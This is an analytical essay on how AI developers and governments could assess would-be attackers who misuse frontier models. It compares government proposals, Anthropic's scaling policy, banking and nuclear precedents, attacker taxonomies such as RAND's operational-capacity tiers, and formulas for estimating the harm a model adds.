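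If Congress adopted the CNAS plan in full, officials would know much more about models, but developers would get only modest help in estimating how many terrorists might want their products. Hersman's plan would help developers more, as would Rosen and Covino's if its warnings to industry were detailed enough. The plans also differ in cost. Egan and colleagues asked for $59.2 million a year for CAISI, which received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 financial year, while Rosen and Covino asked for at least $84 million. Hersman gave no figure for her centre, but suggested that companies share its costs and lend it staff.

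Zelikow and colleagues wanted an international coalition, starting with the American and British AI institutes, because the best researchers come from many countries and would need to believe the work protected more than one country. Hersman thinks a fully joint body would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national ones.

The Trump administration has taken up parts of these ideas. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A presidential memorandum followed three days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises partnerships with willing companies and a reserve of outside experts, which Rosen and Covino had also proposed. The memorandum calls on the FBI and the intelligence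 director's office, among others, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, GovExec (2026) reported, but its stated aim is to get advanced models to national security staff faster. Hersman saw an opportunity in the memorandum, but complained that it focused on cyber threats and treated each partnership as a separate arrangement.

All of these plans would involve companies. Even Zelikow and colleagues, who went furthest in making it a public duty to evaluate threats, saw no prospect of governments matching the money, staff and knowledge of private companies, and expected those companies to do most of the work.

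### What Anthropic will and won't do alone

Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main reason is not that it knows too little about its attackers.

The current version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), lists the measures that Anthropic plans to take for each dangerous capability whatever its rivals do. It also lists more demanding recommendations for all developers, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic introduced this split in version 3.0, in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, notes that this commitment was looser in practice, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its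 safeguards if competitors were not taking equivalent measures.

Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem, in which each party would be better off if all acted but loses by acting alone. The danger to the public depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused to build stronger defences while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The public might be no safer, because an attacker could use a competitor's model.

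The gap between the two sets of measures is widest for state-level attackers. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. But for models that could automate the work of top research teams, the standard calls for a strong argument that even users backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they used the model as customers or stole it. Anthropic's plans for such models include ambitious research into better security, but the company does not promise to keep these attackers out.

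When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it said it had expected from the start that one company might find it "difficult or impossible" to make models robust against misuse by states. It cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level for model parameters is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND had judged that this level was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

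Common rules requiring every developer to adopt Anthropic's recommended safeguards would solve the collective action problem, but Anthropic would know no more than before about what a foreign intelligence service can do. If the government shared everything it knew about foreign hackers, the company could design better defences, but without common rules it would still lose ground to any competitor that didn't bother. Even a company that knew its attacker well and faced no competition might be unable to build defences that reach the security level RAND described.

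Anthropic stresses the gaps in its knowledge of models and competitors. It wrote in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also warns in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether rivals have strong safeguards. It makes no similar general admission about attackers, yet the policy says that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Applying that standard requires judging how strong those attackers are, which Barnett and Thiergart argued outsiders can't do from public information.

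Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic does say it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The developer would then still write the analysis, including its account of who the attackers are.

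### How banks and governments divide the work

Banks and governments have divided a similar task for years. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded by the G7 in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendations require each country to assess its national risks, keep that assessment current and inform financial firms of the results. A government might tell banks, for example, that drug gangs in one region are laundering cash through car dealers.

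Banks combine this with what they know about their own business. They verify who their customers are, look more closely at the risky ones and watch for unusual transactions. A bank that suspects a crime must report it to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports from many firms and passes its findings to investigators. The law protects the bank from liability for reporting in good faith, and forbids it from telling the customer about the report. Governments publish lists of terrorist organisations, so banks don't have to decide for themselves which organisations are terrorist. In the United States, investigators can also send banks the names of suspects through the Treasury, and the banks must search their records for those names.

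This arrangement uses all four of the state's advantages: secret sources, legal powers, a view across firms and the authority to name an enemy. But it still leaves a good deal to the bank. Under the Task Force's standards, a bank must assess how criminals could use a new kind of product before launching it. This is the closest thing in banking to a developer's decision about releasing a model. Banking is therefore a precedent for dividing threat assessment between companies and governments, but a poor precedent for leaving it entirely to governments.

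The comparison works best for common crimes such as fraud and extortion. A government assessing money laundering can learn from a long record of prosecutions and seized assets, but there are very few cases of AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from, even in its secret files. Governments can also publish much of what they know about laundering, because a general description helps banks more than criminals. A detailed profile of a biological threat could itself be dangerous, which is why Hersman's proposal needs cleared staff and tear lines.

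Another difficulty is that national assessments may soon be out of date. Countries tend to revise them every few years, while a leading developer may release several models in a single year, and each release can make more people capable of an attack. Banks can also refuse or freeze an account, whereas people can run an open-weight model on their own computers without one. Its developer therefore has no customer to judge and no suspicious activity to report.

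Copying the banking system would also mean giving up part of Hersman's plan. Banks' reports of suspicious activity identify the customer and are meant for investigators to use, whereas her centre would receive no identifiable user logs and would keep its data away from law enforcement. A government could protect developers from punishment for what they reported and still let the police pursue the users, which is roughly how banking works. Developers might agree to that, but their customers would have to accept that a private conversation with a chatbot could end up in a police file.

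## The case for working from fixed descriptions of attackers

A developer could avoid many of these problems by working from a written description of an attacker instead of trying to learn about real ones. It might describe one trained biologist with $1,000 and three months to spare. Testers would measure how much the model helps such a person, and engineers would build safeguards to stop them, without needing to know whether any such person exists. Makers of safes have long worked this way. They can certify that a safe will hold out for fifteen minutes against a skilled burglar with ordinary tools without knowing who might try to break in.

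*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting AI companies' research secrets, describes the security an organisation needs if it wants to protect a particular secret against an attacker of a particular strength. It covers five strengths of attacker, from hobbyists to the largest state operations, and leaves each organisation to decide which attackers to worry about.

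### How companies describe attackers now

Most leading developers already mention attackers in their frontier safety policies, though few describe them precisely enough to test against. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, copied out every description of a CBRN or cyber attacker from the policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Eight of the twelve gave descriptions like these:

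| Developer | CBRN attackers | Cyber attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | people with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | none |
| G42 | someone with "only introductory biology experience" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
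| Magic | a malicious non-expert or expert | a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | none, only expert teams as a yardstick for the model's speed |
| Microsoft | a "medium-skilled actor" with a technical education; an expert with a PhD | "a low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
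| OpenAI | "novice" actors with a basic technical background | "professional hackers" |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field, and xAI gives at most a label without a description. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release open-weight models, have disclosed little of this kind. Zhang points out that such companies are the most exposed, since they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

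Magic's cyber attacker is the easiest to test against, because the description specifies a level of education, a time period and a budget. "Well-resourced", which Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all use, is much harder to test against. One evaluator might take it to mean $50,000 and another $5 million, and neither would clearly have broken the policy. Zhang makes the same complaint about "expert" and about the line between low and medium skill.

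The vagueness matters more because the companies also promise realism. OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of what it expects threat actors to get out of a model, and Meta wants to imitate "competent, incentivized adversaries". But whether a test is realistic depends on which attacker it is meant to imitate. For instance, testers have to decide whether to give the model five attempts at a problem or a hundred, with one success enough to pass. A hundred attempts might be realistic for a patient group with money, but would be far too many for someone in a hurry. If a policy doesn't specify the attacker, an outsider can't tell whether the testers chose the right number.

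Anthropic has described attackers more specifically since Zhang's survey. He quoted version 3.1 of its policy, which referred to "moderately resourced" teams. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons refers to a "well-resourced team". Anthropic explains in a footnote that this could mean "a program with millions of dollars available" and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

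An evaluator who reads the footnote knows roughly how much to spend and whom to recruit, but not how many people are in the team, what laboratory it has or how long it can keep trying. In the same table, Anthropic also recommends defences against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" without specifying what level of resources or staffing that means.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang wants developers to describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each of which he divides into four or five tiers.

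Technical sophistication is skill with AI models. Attackers in the lowest tier type prompts into a chatbot. Those in higher tiers run models on their own machines, build automated workflows around them or alter their parameters, and the top tier is for pioneers who do what the field thought impossible. Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker already knows about biology, hacking or any other field the attack requires. The lowest tier of organisational capacity is one person or a cluster of up to four, and the highest is an institution of a hundred or more, which can keep what it has learned when members leave. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and premises that the attacker can already use. Zhang divides it into things anyone can get, restricted facilities such as a university laboratory, and facilities that the attacker controls.

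The tiers for money and time are defined in numbers. The financial tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, with boundaries at $50,000 and $1 million in between. The time tiers, which count preparation time, run from less than a day to more than six months, with boundaries at a week and a month in between.

Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attackers had spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million.

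Zhang's evidence on time is weaker. For physical attacks he used 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, and for cyberattacks he used the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed them, a median of 14 days in 2025. He acknowledges that the terrorism cases measure preparation while the cyber cases measure the intrusion itself, and he treats both as rough guides.

One of Zhang's completed profiles describes a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. The researcher works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the goal for several months. He puts the researcher in the third of five tiers for domain knowledge and the second for skill with AI.

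This profile determines much of the test's design. The researcher already knows the science, so a quiz on biological facts would measure help they don't need. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can plan and get round practical obstacles, and recruiting people with PhDs or postdoctoral experience as stand-ins rather than second-year undergraduates. His general advice on the six attributes adds more detail. Testers can supply the steps that the researcher could manage unaided, so that the model doesn't fail the whole task because of an error on one of them. Each volunteer should work alone, and the evaluator should explain how the equipment provided corresponds to a university laboratory. The test should also last long enough for volunteers to get used to the set-up, because results from a single afternoon are weak evidence of what someone could do with months to spare.

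The budget also affects the result. Zhang cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers pay for them to process more text. A tester who spends $50 may therefore underestimate what a model can do for someone with $900, and will learn little about what it can do for a group with $900,000.

His other example is a criminal gang of five people who have between $50,000 and $1 million and want a quick return. They are better with AI than the researcher but know less about their targets. Zhang would test over several consecutive sessions whether the model speeds up the gang's research on a target and lowers the skill they need. If a policy called both the researcher and the gang "moderately capable", an evaluator could easily run the wrong test for one of them.

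Zhang's ratings are open to argument. He writes that the researcher has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, which sounds like the lowest tier, but he chose the second tier, which he defines as people who run models on their own equipment. The difference matters because someone who can run an open-weight model at home doesn't have to get past the filters on a company's chatbot. Still, a reader can spot the problem because Zhang wrote the rating down, whereas no one could check a description like "well-resourced" this way.

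### What a common description makes possible

Shared descriptions of attackers let people compare one laboratory's results with another's. In a March 2026 study that Zhang discusses, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. That result doesn't show how much the same models would help the microbiologist. If one company tests novices and another tests PhDs, a reader may think one model is more dangerous when only the volunteers differ. Comparisons of marginal risk have the same weakness, because each company starts from a different idea of what the attacker could do without the model.

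Zhang gives a warning example from finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social record. Their ratings often disagree, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. Over a third of the disagreement arises because the agencies chose different attributes to rate. Researchers then had to build a common scheme before they could compare the ratings.

To avoid this, Zhang wants developers to fix the description before they see the results, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. A developer's safety policy would describe its attackers by all six attributes, and the document that accompanies a new model would explain how each test matched them. An independent auditor would check both. A public registry, with dangerous details removed, would show which kinds of attacker developers had tested for and which they had neglected.

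### RAND's five tiers

Zhang drew on a simpler scheme from RAND (2024), a report on preventing the theft of model parameters. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
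| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | well-known criminal groups, and company insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | a year | up to $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | top-priority operations of the most capable states |

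Each tier has a matching security level, so a company that reaches level 3 should usually be able to stop OC3 attackers. Other researchers have also applied the tiers to risks other than theft. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical gang at roughly the OC3 level, with about ten people and $1 million. It assumes that the gang rents ransomware from a larger criminal operation and has no prior access to its victim. Some of the gang's habits come from public reports by British and American agencies on real gangs. A fixed description can thus save a developer from investigating attackers itself, but it still relies on investigations by others.

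Even RAND's figures are partly open to interpretation. A company at security level 2 should "likely" thwart most attacks by OC2 attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises the detail in RAND's account of the attacker, but notes that "likely" has no probability attached. The review therefore gave only half marks on this point to a policy that promised protection "generally aligned with" level 2. A company that stopped 60 per cent of such attacks and one that stopped 99 per cent could both claim to have kept that promise.

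RAND's single scale is easy to use, but it fits some attackers badly. Zhang's microbiologist has the budget of an OC1 attacker and the patience of an OC3 attacker, and the scale leaves out scientific training because RAND was writing about theft. RAND also had to put insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs, on the grounds that the two cost about the same to defend against, although an employee may have very little money and a great deal of access. Zhang's scheme can describe all these people, but it is much more complicated. Its 29 tiers allow 12,500 combinations, and nobody could test more than a few of them.

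RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), a comment on NIST's first draft, also argued that developers needed more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounties for people who find flaws. The violent group with some funding in NIST's second draft is closer to a class a company could test against, but two companies could still assume very different budgets for it.

### Who writes the description for nuclear plants

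Nuclear security offers a precedent in which a government writes the description and companies work from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors in the United States, sets a design basis threat, a description of attackers that covers matters such as how they might be armed and whether they have inside help. The NRC publishes an outline and restricts access to the details. A plant's operator has to show that its guards and barriers could cope with the attack described, but doesn't have to work out which terrorist groups are interested in reactors.

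The operator's duty also has a limit. NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, which dates from 1967, exempts a company applying for a reactor licence from having to design the plant to withstand attacks by the country's enemies. NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* applies the same exemption to standard reactor designs and some other permits, and defines the enemy as "a foreign government or other person". "Other person" could cover many terrorists, so the NRC in effect sets the limit of the operator's duty when it decides which attackers to include in the design basis threat.

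AI companies might welcome a similar exclusion, but it would work less well for them. If a hostile air force threatened a reactor, the US military could try to stop it from outside the plant. But a foreign intelligence service stealing a model would be inside the company's network, perhaps with an employee's help, and the government can't easily defend that network from outside. States are also the attackers most able to steal a model, so excusing companies from defending against them would leave out the hardest part of the problem.

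A more workable version would have companies defend themselves against the lower tiers of attackers and get help with the upper ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading developers could probably start on the first three security levels now. They expect some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government assistance. A company can train its own staff to spot fraudulent emails, but it would need help to run background checks to a government standard.

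Some body would have to write an AI equivalent of the design basis threat, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes several that could. The researchers studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In their most demanding option, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, with power to inspect companies and suspend their operations. Its standards would include goals for protection against states, which the nuclear rules exclude. Alternatively, the government could set standards only for developers that want to sell to federal agencies, or an industry consortium could certify its members. The researchers also consider leaving companies to regulate themselves, with the government sharing intelligence and expertise.

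The new institute could set the highest standard, but Mitch and colleagues expect it to burden companies the most. A consortium would know more about what companies can manage, but it might choose an attacker that is easy to defend against so that more companies would join. Federal purchasing rules wouldn't cover developers that don't want government business.

These proposals mainly concern the companies' own security. Describing people who misuse a model through an ordinary account, or download an open one, would require biologists and terrorism researchers as well as hacking experts. NIST has not given that work to any agency, and under Zhang's plan the developer would do it.

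### Choosing the attackers and keeping them up to date

If developers write the descriptions, they can choose attackers they know they can stop. A company that defends itself well against OC2 attackers can truthfully publish that it passed, even if criminal gangs are the real danger. In the audit Zhang outlines, the auditor would check that the company had filled in all six attributes and tested accordingly, but not whether it had picked the right attacker.

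Zhang replies that a common scheme doesn't require companies to agree on which attackers matter, and that it makes their disagreements visible. This is partly right. If a company's policy covers only lone novices, a rival or a journalist can ask why it left out the microbiologist, an omission they might not notice in a vague policy. But the company can ignore the question, whereas a nuclear plant operator can't ignore the NRC. The scheme therefore works best if someone other than the developer chooses at least a minimum set of attackers.

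Choosing the descriptions requires some knowledge of real attackers, which is hardest to get for states. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who relied on published cases would therefore underestimate these attackers. Budgets can also be a poor guide to what a state can do, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

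A fixed description may be a good way to use secret knowledge. Six of the 32 people RAND interviewed were government national security staff. They could help judge what a top state operation might manage, and RAND could publish the averaged result without revealing how any of them knew. One such exercise can serve every developer, including small ones with no investigators or contacts in the intelligence agencies. It also partly avoids the problem Barnett and Thiergart raised, that a company's testers can't know how good a state's hackers are, though the company would still have to trust the published description.

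Descriptions also go out of date. RAND's definitions were the same in 2026 as in 2024, although by 2026 some individuals were using AI to do the work of whole teams. RAND partly allows for this by defining OC3 as operations roughly comparable to those of ten professionals, so one person with a good enough AI model could qualify. More people can therefore meet the definition without any change to its wording. But a company that thinks of OC3 as "criminal gangs" may not notice that it now includes some people working alone.

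The budgets in these descriptions need more frequent review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an attacker could do with the same computing power after two years what once took eight times as much. Zhang's $1,000 attacker of 2028 may therefore be much more dangerous than his $1,000 attacker of 2026, and a test designed for the earlier one would be too easy.

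The obvious remedy is to revise the descriptions regularly, and after any surprise. The NRC strengthened its design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under Zhang's plan, a new model or a change in the developer's description of its attackers would trigger an audit, but a change in the attackers would not. Someone would have to watch for changes in the attackers, using evidence from banned accounts, criminal cases and intelligence. This is also threat-actor assessment, but one body could do it for the whole industry every year or so, instead of every company doing it before each release.

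Even an up-to-date description covers only what an attacker can do. Zhang deliberately based his six attributes on capacity, so they leave out motive and the number of people who might attack, which NIST's draft includes. A tester can work without this information, but someone deciding whether to release the model may need it, because the test could show that the model would help a lone microbiologist without showing whether there is any such person to worry about.

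## How much a risk estimate depends on facts about actors

To estimate how much harm a model would do after release, a developer needs at least a guess at the number of attackers. Fairly simple arithmetic determines how accurate that guess has to be.

### The formula and an invented example

Start by sorting the people who might misuse the model into classes, such as novices, trained specialists and criminal gangs. For each class, estimate the harm its members would do in a year with the model, subtract the harm they would do without it, and add up the differences:

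$$\text{added harm per year} = \sum_i N_i \,(a_i' p_i' - a_i p_i)\, h_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of actors in class $i$, $a_i$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_i$ is the harm from one success. $a_i'$ and $p_i'$ are the values of $a_i$ and $p_i$ with the model. People who would never have tried without the model form a separate class with $a_i = 0$.

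| Term | Where a developer could get the figure |
|---|---|
| Success rate with the model | mostly its own tests, though these rarely cover a whole attack |
| Success rate without the model | partly the control group in an uplift study, partly the record of real attacks |
| Number of actors | knowledge of the world |
| Attempt rates, with and without the model | knowledge of the world, including how the model would change people's plans |
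| Harm per success | knowledge of targets, defences and emergency services |

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is only one class of attacker, and tests show that the model raises the chance of success from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent per attempt. A successful attack kills 10,000 people, so the model adds 40 deaths per attempt on average (0.4 per cent of 10,000). Nobody knows how many attempts the class makes, but informed guesses range from one a decade to ten a year, and the model doesn't change that number. The model therefore adds an average of 4 deaths a year at the low guess and 400 at the high one.

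An error in the tests would matter much less. If the true rise in the success rate were half or double what the developer measured, the estimate at one attempt a year would be 20 or 80 deaths instead of 40. The developer could pay for a larger and better uplift study and still not know whether the model adds 4 deaths a year or 400.

These figures are averages over long periods, and in most years nobody would die. Even at ten attempts a year with the model's help, an attack would succeed only about once in 20 years. Because successful attacks are so rare, the guesses are also hard to check against history. At ten attempts a year without the model, an attack would succeed once a century on average, so fifty years without a successful attack would be quite likely. Records of failed attempts would be more useful, because there would be about 500 of them over those fifty years.

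If the model also encourages people to try, the two effects multiply. Suppose it raises the success rate and also doubles attempts from one a year to two. Expected deaths then go from 10 a year to 100, so the model adds 90 deaths a year instead of 40.

### When the number of attempts decides the matter

A hundredfold uncertainty is a problem if it could change the decision. Suppose the company, or a regulator, will tolerate up to 50 added deaths a year. At 40 deaths per attempt, the model would exceed that limit if there were more than 1.25 attempts a year. Some guesses are below that number and others are above it, so the company can't tell whether it can release the model without a better estimate of the number of attempts, which testing the model can't provide.

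The model fails even at the lowest guess if the tolerance is one death a year, and passes even at the highest if the tolerance is 1,000. In both cases the company can decide without knowing more about attackers.

The company can also compare two safeguards against the same attackers. If one filter cuts attackers' success rate with the model to 0.2 per cent and another cuts it to 0.3 per cent, the first leaves 10 added deaths per attempt and the second leaves 20. The first is better however many attempts there are. But if it costs far more or turns away many honest biologists, the company has to decide whether the lives saved justify that, which again depends on the number of attempts.

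Facts about actors also matter when different safeguards work on different people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each successful attack kills 10,000 people. Novices make ten attempts a year, and the model raises their success rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Trained specialists make one attempt a year, and the model raises their success rate by half, from 2 to 3 per cent. The model then adds 90 deaths a year through novices and 100 through specialists. A company that looked only at relative uplift would concentrate on the novices, which would be a serious mistake if specialists actually made three attempts a year, because the model would then add 300 deaths through them.

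### Counting ransomware gangs

Researchers have begun to put real figures into sums like this one, though *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts only a few publications on how to do it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the organisation SaferAI, set out six steps. They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of actor, a target and a kind of attack. They break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. Next they estimate all of these for a world without AI, using historical rates and case studies. They then pick benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to indicate what a model can do, and ask experts how each estimate would change if a model could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer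 draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a spread of possible totals.

Murray and colleagues keep the number of actors separate from the number of attempts because a model can affect them differently. It may tempt new people to attack, and it may let existing attackers work faster.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including the one by the ten-person ransomware gang with $1 million described earlier. To estimate the number of such gangs, the researchers started with the criminal services that rent out ransomware. One of these, LockBit, had 193 client gangs and individuals at its height. The researchers assumed 150 clients for each of the three largest services and 50 for each of five others, a total of 700, and assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They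 then assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs attacked companies of the size in the scenario, that 40 per cent of the remainder both locked and stole their victims' data, and that 29 per cent of the rest broke in by the same route as in the scenario. This left about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

The reasoning is clear enough that readers can see how the answer could have come out differently. The researchers had estimated that about 80 ransomware services were active, but they counted the clients of only eight. Their sources' figures for the share of attacks that both locked and stole data ranged from 30 to 96 per cent, partly because the sources counted different things. The researchers chose 40 per cent because it was the easiest figure to use. Using 96 per cent would have more than doubled their estimate of the number of gangs.

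They estimated each gang's yearly attempts in three ways. A gang of ten people has enough working hours for about 150. Working back from the successes of known criminals gave 350, and the income a gang would need to keep its members motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year. Using the lowest and highest estimates for both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang, the total ranges from 75 to 20,000.

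Nobody knows the success rates here as well as the developer did in the invented example. The researchers gave a range for the success rate at each stage of the attack. About one attempt in 6,000 would bring in a ransom if every stage were at the bottom of its range, and about one in five if every stage were at the top. Combining extremes this way exaggerates the uncertainty about both success and actors, but the uncertainty about success is clearly not small compared with the uncertainty about actors. The researchers' own analysis found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total, but that finding relies heavily on simulated experts. Human experts estimated AI's effects in only one of the nine scenarios, and an AI model playing five different specialists estimated them in the other eight.

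The nine human experts, out of 43 invited, disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage than about success rates. The gap grew as they imagined more capable models. Some of this is because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about how ransomware crime works. Some thought AI would bring in newcomers who could reuse old, freely available code. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, since LockBit had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from anyone who wanted to join, and victims take a threat more seriously when they know the gang's name. Some expected AI to allow more attempts by automating the slowest work, while others doubted that gangs would want to attract the police by attacking much more often.

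These disputes are about criminals, so a better test of the model would not resolve them. Someone who had infiltrated a gang or read its seized messages might be able to resolve them. The researchers note that much of the data they wanted is not public, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leaves out the link between how likely attacks are to succeed and how many people attempt them, because it estimates the two separately. More people will probably attempt attacks that become more likely to succeed, so the method may underestimate the effect of a model that makes a difficult attack easy.

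### Starting from total losses

For common crimes there is a way to avoid counting attackers. If the model changes only the success rate, the added harm from a class of attackers equals the harm they already do, multiplied by the proportional rise in success:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{existing harm} \times \left(\frac{p'}{p} - 1\right)$$

If a type of fraud costs victims $1 billion a year and a model makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed, the model adds $500 million a year to the losses, whether 100 people or 10,000 commit the fraud. The developer needs to know only the total loss, which victims can help to establish.

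*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from a total of this kind, the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI, which it takes to be about $500 billion a year. Other researchers built that estimate, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, from a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a company that relied on official complaints would start from a figure that is far too low.

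They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add to each. In tests, that model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten tries. They calculate that it would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could buy access to it. They compare this with $1 billion, the figure California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

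For unrestricted sale, the result is well over the line even if the true cost of cybercrime is at the bottom of the range. It stays over the line if the two least skilled classes of attacker, which account for 73 per cent of the added harm, are left out. The model is therefore in the same position as the one in the invented example with a tolerance of one death, and better information about attackers would be unlikely to change the conclusion. For sale only to vetted customers, the result is much closer to the line and depends on the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues calculate that vetting and monitoring would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open sale, and they have no evidence on whether any real system does that.

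They describe all their settings as illustrative. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes the total too high, perhaps by a lot for mass phishing. And because they chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, the model can't show which attackers matter most. Threat-actor assessment is supposed to find out, among other things, whether a company should worry more about petty fraudsters or skilled gangs, but here they assumed the answer.

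The shortcut also fails for new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never attacked power stations, the existing harm from such attacks is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists this among the limits of its approach. The researchers would have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would start attacking power stations.

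### Why the same method stalls in biology

Biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful total to multiply. Anterola and colleagues write down the same formula for biology, with casualties in place of dollars, but give no figure for the number of attacks or the deaths each would cause. In their account, the yearly number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses about biology but have no outcomes to check them against, whereas a wrong estimate in cyber will eventually conflict with the record of breaches and losses.

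Developers have some measurements of uplift. In Anthropic's trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the company published no margins of error. An earlier RAND experiment with older models found no significant difference between attack plans made with AI and those made without it.

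Even if the ratio is about two, a company can't say how many lives are at stake without knowing the initial risk, because doubling a moderate risk adds many more expected deaths than doubling a very small one. A plan that scores twice as high also doesn't make an attack twice as likely to succeed. Much of the difficulty lies in getting materials and in practical skill, where AI may help less, although Anterola and colleagues cite signs that this is changing. In biology, then, the developer lacks good figures for success rates as well as for actors, so a government that shared everything it knew about terrorist groups would fill only part of the gap.

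Researchers who want a numerical risk estimate have to rely on people's judgment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that its filters make an AI assistant safe enough. The paper measures how long it takes to get round the filters, a test the company can run. But to turn the result into a yearly risk, it uses experts' estimates of how many people would try to make a dangerous pathogen and how much time each would spend. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, which leaves out anyone whom the assistant itself encourages to try.

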